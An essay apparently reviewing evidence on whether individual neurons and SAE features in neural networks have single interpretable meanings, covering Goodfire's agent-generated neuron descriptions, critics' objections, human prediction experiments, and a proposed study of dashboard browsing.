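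Another 7% of poles have two related jobs, and Cammarata says 2–4% are not yet understood. All the groups together add up to about 100%, so a pole that really mixed unrelated things would have to be among those not yet understood, where it would look like a gap in the researchers' knowledge.

A long footnote in the essay explains that the numbers depend on how weak a firing the reader considers and how much counts as "one thing". One neuron fires most strongly on Donald Trump, and more weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered strong firings, but he calls those samples relatively small. He doesn't think a single score matters much, and says he kept a number because early reviewers felt lost without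 one.

### What the AI agents did

On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), with Cammarata among its five authors. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many groups of neurons and uses only some of them for each token. AI agents ran experiments on neurons and described each one in ordinary language. Other tests then measured how useful the descriptions were, so success no longer depended only on a person's impression.

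In one test, a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. In another, the judge predicted the neuron's activity on each token. Deleting a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and replacing the neuron's activity with the judge's predicted values recovered 73% of the damage that this kind of replacement could repair. The agents' descriptions also let a model write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

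The token-by-token test is the most convincing of these, because a vague description does little to help the judge decide where the neuron fires and how strongly, but it applies only where the neuron is highly active. The text-writing test shows that a description captures the peak of a neuron's range, but a model that could revise its text many times might reach a high activation without understanding much.

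To defend their focus on strong firings, Tigges and colleagues deleted the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts on each run, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If the model barely uses weak firings, leaving them out of a description does less harm than critics of top-activating examples usually suggest. The strong firings they study, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's values, also cover far more than the twenty or so passages on a dashboard. But a small average loss could hide larger errors on rare kinds of text.

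They also described a neuron's function by tracing which earlier neurons make it fire and which later ones use its output, then grouped its firings into "modes" by what they do. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for "Tornado". The paper says some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is a more modest claim than the title of Cammarata's essay makes.

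### Can a loose enough description fit any neuron?

Neel Nanda's main objection is that the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, seems to have had a similarly mild reaction, but the evidence is second-hand. Mowshowitz reproduces a post by Evžen Wybitul, who lists Gao among the researchers who said the essay was fine while OpenAI staff outside the field celebrated it.

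A description can score well and still be too broad. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and its description fits every one of those passages but also fits a tenth of all other text. A judge using this description to classify 50 passages that activate the neuron and 50 random ones would get all of the first group and about 45 of the second right, for a score of 95%. But in ordinary text, about 100 of every 1,000 passages would fit the description, and only one of those would activate the neuron. Nothing suggests that Goodfire's descriptions are this broad, but a score of 95% against random text can't rule it out. A harder test would use near misses, such as passages about other western states for the Colorado neuron.

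Cammarata's advice to readers makes descriptions broader. When he is stuck, he asks how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns. That question helps readers move from "cats and cars" to a shape, but it also moves them towards words that fit more things. He also writes that polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron", meaning that nobody has a good explanation yet. The cause may be the tools, the explanations or the network's training, and he still lists superposition as a possibility. But if a reader blames the tools for every unexplained neuron, no neuron can be evidence against the theory.

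One neuron in a frontier model shows careful reading at its best. It fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. Then he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words, which a quick reader would have missed. Still, a long web address contains many pairs of letters, and some addresses will contain "pr" by chance. A better test is to encode new words, half with "pr" and half without, and see whether the neuron fires only on the words with "pr".

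The phrase "related offshoots" needs a similar test. If each idea has 20 close neighbours, three steps can reach as many as 8,000 ideas, so a chain of associations can link most things a neuron might respond to. Researchers could take the neurons said to have two related jobs, swap the second jobs among them at random, and ask people who don't know which pairs are real whether the jobs in each pair are related. If they say yes to 90% of the real pairs and 20% of the swapped ones, the relation is probably real, but if they say yes to 80% of the swapped ones, "related" means very little.

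Cammarata's theory also predicts the order in which a neuron learns the patterns it fires on. The neuron for "do it yourself" should fire on "iy" early in training, then on "diy", and only later on the whole phrase. A researcher could predict such a sequence from the finished neuron and check it against copies of the model saved earlier in training. Cammarata says that watching neurons grow this way is now easier and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. The evidence would be stronger if researchers made their predictions before seeing the earlier copies.

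His other answer to looseness is that neurons constrain one another, like entries in a crossword. A neuron that detects a V should get its input from earlier neurons that detect the two slanted edges, and its weights should require those edges to be in the right places. A reader can't adjust the weights to fit an explanation, but the constraint is much weaker if the descriptions of the earlier neurons are flexible too.

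Tigges and colleagues also include random directions as a baseline in their study of how neurons work. If agents could describe a random mixture of neurons as precisely as a real one, the precision would come from the agents and the text rather than from the neuron. For example, one neuron is described as tracking "a sense of righteousness" when a bargain purchase beats the expensive alternative. That description is usefully specific because it could be proved wrong, but a capable model can write a specific sentence about almost any collection of passages.

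### What other researchers have found since

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some support from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, judged neurons by what each adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the model more likely to output "John" in references to both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's automatic label, which describes when it fires, doesn't mention John. Cammarata describes a similar error, in which a tool used only earlier text and so missed that the Titanic neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

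Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, so it doesn't measure how many neurons have more than one meaning. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This result also depends partly on what counts as related.

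Other evidence suggests that even careful reading of neurons leaves things out. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs applied to the early layers of Cammarata's own example model separated some mixed neurons into cleaner features. That doesn't refute the V reading, since an SAE could also split one shape into its cat and car versions. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a network can have mixed neurons even without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, and represents dogs as A plus B and cars as A minus B. It has only as many features as neurons, yet A responds to both dogs and cars. Someone studying only A could look in vain for a link between dogs and cars, because understanding A's response requires looking at both neurons.

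The choice of texts is another problem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises Goodfire's work but argues that its results depend on the texts used to study the neurons. This research began partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A neuron that is clear on ordinary text may do something else in those situations, as the work on BERT's neurons suggests.

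Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. In his example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and a good description of every neuron doesn't describe any of the pairs. Tigges and colleagues have made a start on this problem by tracing connections between neurons. Dean Ball, a supporter whose *The Beauty of Something Grown* appeared soon after the essay, concedes that Cammarata may be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from that.

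In late November, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) independently checked the 2.9% result by measuring how many neurons 23 open models have to keep on each token for their loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Goodfire's model had kept 7.8% of the neurons in the experts it used, with one always-active expert left untouched. In the Gemma 3 family, the share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest, so weak firings matter more there than one would expect from Goodfire's figure. The share fell with size in all four families of models without experts. But the number of neurons needed per token rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every neuron had a clear description, explaining one of the largest model's predictions would mean reading about twenty times as many descriptions.

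## Whether looking at examples makes people better at predicting a model

Cammarata spotted the V in the cat-and-car neuron after thousands of hours with the model, and a defender of browsing could say that those hours trained his eye. Experiments on people can help test that claim. Seeing a unit's strongest examples might help someone predict what else will activate it, and reading hundreds of units might make someone a better judge of the next one, or a better researcher. Researchers have often tested how much examples help with a single unit, at first on image models and more recently on a language model. They have tested the benefit of long practice much less, though it matters more to people who browse.

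### Predicting image units

In most of the image studies, a unit is a channel, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believed was the first experiment on how well people can predict what activates units in the middle of a network. They used Inception v1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron. Participants saw images that strongly activated a unit, usually alongside images that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

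Some participants saw photographs as examples, and others saw synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting the pixels until the unit fires as strongly as possible. Many researchers believed that synthetic images showed more precisely what a unit responds to, and Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline. In the first experiment, with ten people, accuracy was 92% with photographs, 82% with synthetic images and close to chance with no examples. When people answered correctly, they were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Photographs also had the advantage in a second experiment with 23 people. A single photograph raised accuracy to 73%, and a single synthetic image raised it to about 65%.

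This is encouraging for dashboards, because a list of top-activating passages is the text equivalent of the photographs. But the researchers deliberately made the task as easy as they could. One of the two new photographs was among those that activated the unit most in the collection, and the other was among those that activated it least. A dashboard reader also has to judge passages that fall between those extremes.

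#### Harder versions of the task

A person who understands a unit should also know which part of a picture activates it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different place. The 323 crowd workers had to say which copy would activate the unit more.

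People were 66–68% accurate with example images, whichever type they saw, and 60% accurate without any. Someone who ignored the unit and always picked the copy with the main object uncovered would have scored about 63%. So the examples raised accuracy by six to eight points, and people who saw them beat that simple rule by only about three to five. The examples seem to help people recognize what sort of picture activates a unit much more than they help them understand why. Some units, such as one that apparently responded to yellow and black, were far easier than others, and people did worse than chance on at least one.

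Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, reused the two-photograph task to test whether bigger models are easier to interpret. More than 1,900 people answered questions about 767 units in nine models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for every model. None was easier to interpret than Inception v1, the oldest, and the newest designs were slightly harder.

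They then made the task harder for two of the models by choosing the new photographs from less extreme points in the unit's activation range. The easiest version used the most and least activating photographs, and the next used photographs at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more than almost all others. The examples on the screen stayed the same, but accuracy dropped sharply when they were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. The units that people found easiest in the first version weren't reliably the easiest in the harder one, so a clear page of examples was a poor guide to how well people understood the rest of the unit's behaviour.

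These experiments are now mostly of historical interest. They tested individual units in old models, while most people who browse today look at SAE features in language models.

### Predicting language-model features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, applied the idea to SAE features. The participants, who were the researchers themselves, saw five short passages. Four activated a feature at about the same strength, and the task was to pick out the fifth, which activated some other feature but not this one. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The features came from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model.

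They averaged 65% on 56 features, and 78% when the four passages were among the feature's strongest. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points for the weakest firings but stayed well above chance, so weak firings weren't just noise. On a set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests they found the same features clear.

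The task didn't require anyone to write a label. Paulo and Belrose think a feature can be interpretable even if no short phrase captures it, as long as a person can tell which texts belong. This supports the idea that browsing can give people an understanding they can't easily put into words. But the task is easy in the same way that automatic label scoring is, because the odd passage is unrelated rather than a near miss.

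Accuracies from tasks with different chance levels are hard to compare. Suppose that a person either knows the answer or guesses. If $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ is the chance level, the share of answers the person knew is

$$k = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

This is a crude model, since people often have a hunch that is better than a guess, but it puts the results on one scale:

| Task | Accuracy | Chance | Share known |
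|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, photographs | 92% | 50% | 84% |
| Borowski and colleagues, synthetic images | 82% | 50% | 64% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, nine models, photographs | about 80% | 50% | about 60% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares, with examples | 66–68% | 50% | 32–36% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered squares, no examples | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Paulo and Belrose, all strengths | 65% | 20% | 56% |
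| Paulo and Belrose, strongest passages | 78% | 20% | about 73% |

People do learn something real from a page of examples, and they learn most about the cases that look like the examples.

### Does practice help?

None of these experiments trained people by having them read hundreds of units, but some compared people with different amounts of experience. In the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, experts did no better than lay people, though anyone familiar with this kind of network counted as an expert. With only 23 people and accuracy around 90% on photographs, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. In the task with covered squares, the two lead researchers, who had designed the task and knew it extremely well, beat the crowd workers by only one to six points.

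Before and after the main task, Borowski and colleagues also asked participants how intuitive the synthetic images seemed. The ratings rose significantly for one of the three units. Unlike people who browse dashboards, participants learned after each answer whether they were right.

So the basic skill of seeing what examples have in common seems to be widespread and to need little training. Experience with browsing plausibly matters more for harder judgements, such as noticing that some Bengali and some Base64 share the letters "pr", or deciding which of a thousand features is worth a week of work. These experiments don't test that.

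### False findings in free exploration

In the prediction tasks, the experimenters chose the unit and the question, whereas a person who browses chooses both. The closest experiment on this kind of browsing is about charts. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) let people explore data freely and then counted how many of their discoveries were false. Zgraggen's doctoral thesis, *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (2018), gives a full account.

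The 28 participants were students who had taken at least introductory statistics. Each had up to 15 minutes to explore data on either a shop's customers or people's sleep, using a tool for drawing and filtering charts. The instructions asked them to write down any "reliable observations". The researchers had invented the data, so they knew which relationships were real. Of the 66 possible pairs among the 12 columns, only six were related, such as age and spending, and the rest were independent.

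The students wrote down 155 checkable observations. Based on the averages that Zgraggen reports, 119 claimed a pattern, and 91 of those, about three in four, were false. The other 36 claimed no pattern, and only one was false. On average, 37.5% of a student's observations were right. The students did better than if they had named pairs at random, which would have been right about one time in ten, although many of their claims were about averages in particular groups instead of pairs.

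The researchers also recorded where the students looked and went through the recordings with them afterwards. They found another 620 comparisons that the students had made but not written down, four for every reported observation. These comparisons don't appear in the final notes, but they affect how reliable the notes are. Zgraggen turned the observations into statistical tests to see what would have caught the mistakes. When he ran the tests on the data the students had explored, and corrected only for the number of reported observations, an average of 11% of the findings that passed were false. When he used fresh data, or included the unreported comparisons in the correction, about 5–6% were false.

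#### What this means for someone scanning features

The three-in-four figure doesn't carry over to feature dashboards, because it depends on how many real patterns there were to find. Let $b$ be the share of a reader's possible interpretations that are true, $s$ the chance that the reader accepts a true one, and $e$ the chance that the reader accepts a false one. The share of accepted interpretations that are false is

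$$\frac{e(1-b)}{e(1-b) + s\,b}$$

A reader who judges every interpretation with the same care can still be wrong much more often about the startling ones they accept, because fewer startling interpretations are true. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of true interpretations and 10% of false ones. Perhaps 90% of ordinary interpretations, such as "this feature fires on the word Monday", are true, so about 1% of those the reader accepts will be false. Perhaps only 1% of startling interpretations, such as "this feature fires when the model is hiding its intentions", are true, so about 93% of those the reader accepts will be false.

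If a reader treats each feature's page the same way, scanning 5,000 features instead of 50 produces a hundred times as many false readings but doesn't raise the share that are false.

Comparisons that people make but don't report are easier to count for feature dashboards than for charts. Zgraggen needed eye-tracking and long interviews to count them, but a website could log which features someone opened. A researcher could then report that a feature was the most interesting of the 800 they had looked at. Testing on new texts is a better remedy, because a person can write or collect them in minutes, while new data from a survey or a medical trial can be very expensive.

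In *Odds and insights*, a crowdsourced study of decisions based on charts, participants controlled false discoveries less well than an ideal statistical procedure would have, even though they were paid in a way that rewarded caution. The statistician John Tukey, who did much to make data exploration respectable, agreed with modern critics that exploratory findings shouldn't be treated as confirmed. According to *The garden of forking paths in visualization* (Pu and Kay, 2018), he called doing so "destructively foolish".

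### What users of a feature browser reported

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, September 2025) reports user tests of a tool for exploring SAE features. The tool takes a concept, suggests which layer's SAE to use, and maps the features so that those with similar labels are close together. Users can then test a feature on their own text or steer the model with it.

The 12 participants were computer science students who had taken part in language-model research, and three had experience in explaining AI systems. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes finding the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then had 20 minutes to choose a topic such as food or history, explore freely, and find and validate at least one feature. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

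Participants' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, ranged from 4.33 for how easy the tool was to learn to 4.67 for whether they would use it again. The statement "The Feature Details View helps me understand the semantic meaning of features" averaged 4.42. Many participants said they had discovered things about features that they hadn't been looking for, and most enjoyed exploring.

The paper says that the tool helps researchers build "more accurate mental models" of features, but its user study measured whether people felt helped. The students in the chart experiment probably felt that they were learning, too. The researchers report no score for whether participants in the user study understood a feature correctly, and they didn't compare the tool with Neuronpedia or with no tool. The task about negative emotions would have been easy to score, for example by checking each chosen feature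 on new emotional and neutral texts.

The tool does encourage checking, which most browsers leave to the user. For each feature, it compares how strongly passages activate it with how well they match its label, and shows the mismatches. In one example, an expert looking at a feature labeled as being about plants noticed that it activated strongly on a passage that used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature was at least partly about the word. Showing mismatches could plausibly make exploration more accurate, and a study that scored users' correctness could test whether it does.

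The questionnaire also says little about how professionals use dashboards. What is known about that seems to come mostly from researchers' own accounts.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares the later research of people who browse with that of people who don't, and perhaps no experiment has. Comparing researchers who already browse with those who don't would tell us little about the effect of browsing, because people with more time, better models or more skill at spotting patterns may both browse more and do better research.

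A fair test would assign people at random, which a training programme for new interpretability researchers could do at the start of a term, before participants form habits. For two weeks, one group would read feature dashboards with no set question. Another would work on small tasks with measurable answers, which Google DeepMind thinks is the better way to develop judgement. A third would read the model's ordinary outputs, to show whether any benefit comes from features or just from spending time with a model.

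All three groups would take the same test before and after. Participants would predict which new texts activate features from a dictionary none of them had seen. The texts should include weak activations and near misses, since people do well on the extremes without training. Some of the dashboards should come from a random network, as a control. Participants would also predict the effects of steering with a feature and rate their confidence in each answer. Browsing would have trained judgement only if the group that browsed became more accurate, not just more confident.

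The test could also cover models' mistakes. The browser in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* has a panel showing which categories a classifier got right and which it confused on the texts that activate a feature. Organisers could hide that panel and ask people to predict what it shows.

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect. Let $\sigma$ be the spread in people's scores and $\delta$ the difference between two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

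$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. If scores typically vary by 10 points, a 10-point benefit needs about 16 people per group, while a 5-point benefit needs 64. Short tests are cheap to run. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used the covered-squares task with 191 online participants, who each earned $1.40 for about seven minutes, or $267 in total. Two weeks of a new researcher's time costs far more.

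The harder part is following people afterwards. Six months later, judges who don't know who was in which group could count how many of each person's hypotheses had held up on new data, and how many led to something a simple baseline wouldn't have found. If people average two confirmed findings each and browsing raises that to three, a study would need about 40 people per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If browsing raises the average only to two and a half, the study would need about 144 per group, which is probably more than one programme can supply. Several programmes could pool their results if they agreed on the test in advance. Even a study with a few dozen people would show whether two weeks of browsing has a large effect on prediction, and the claim about intuition requires at least that.
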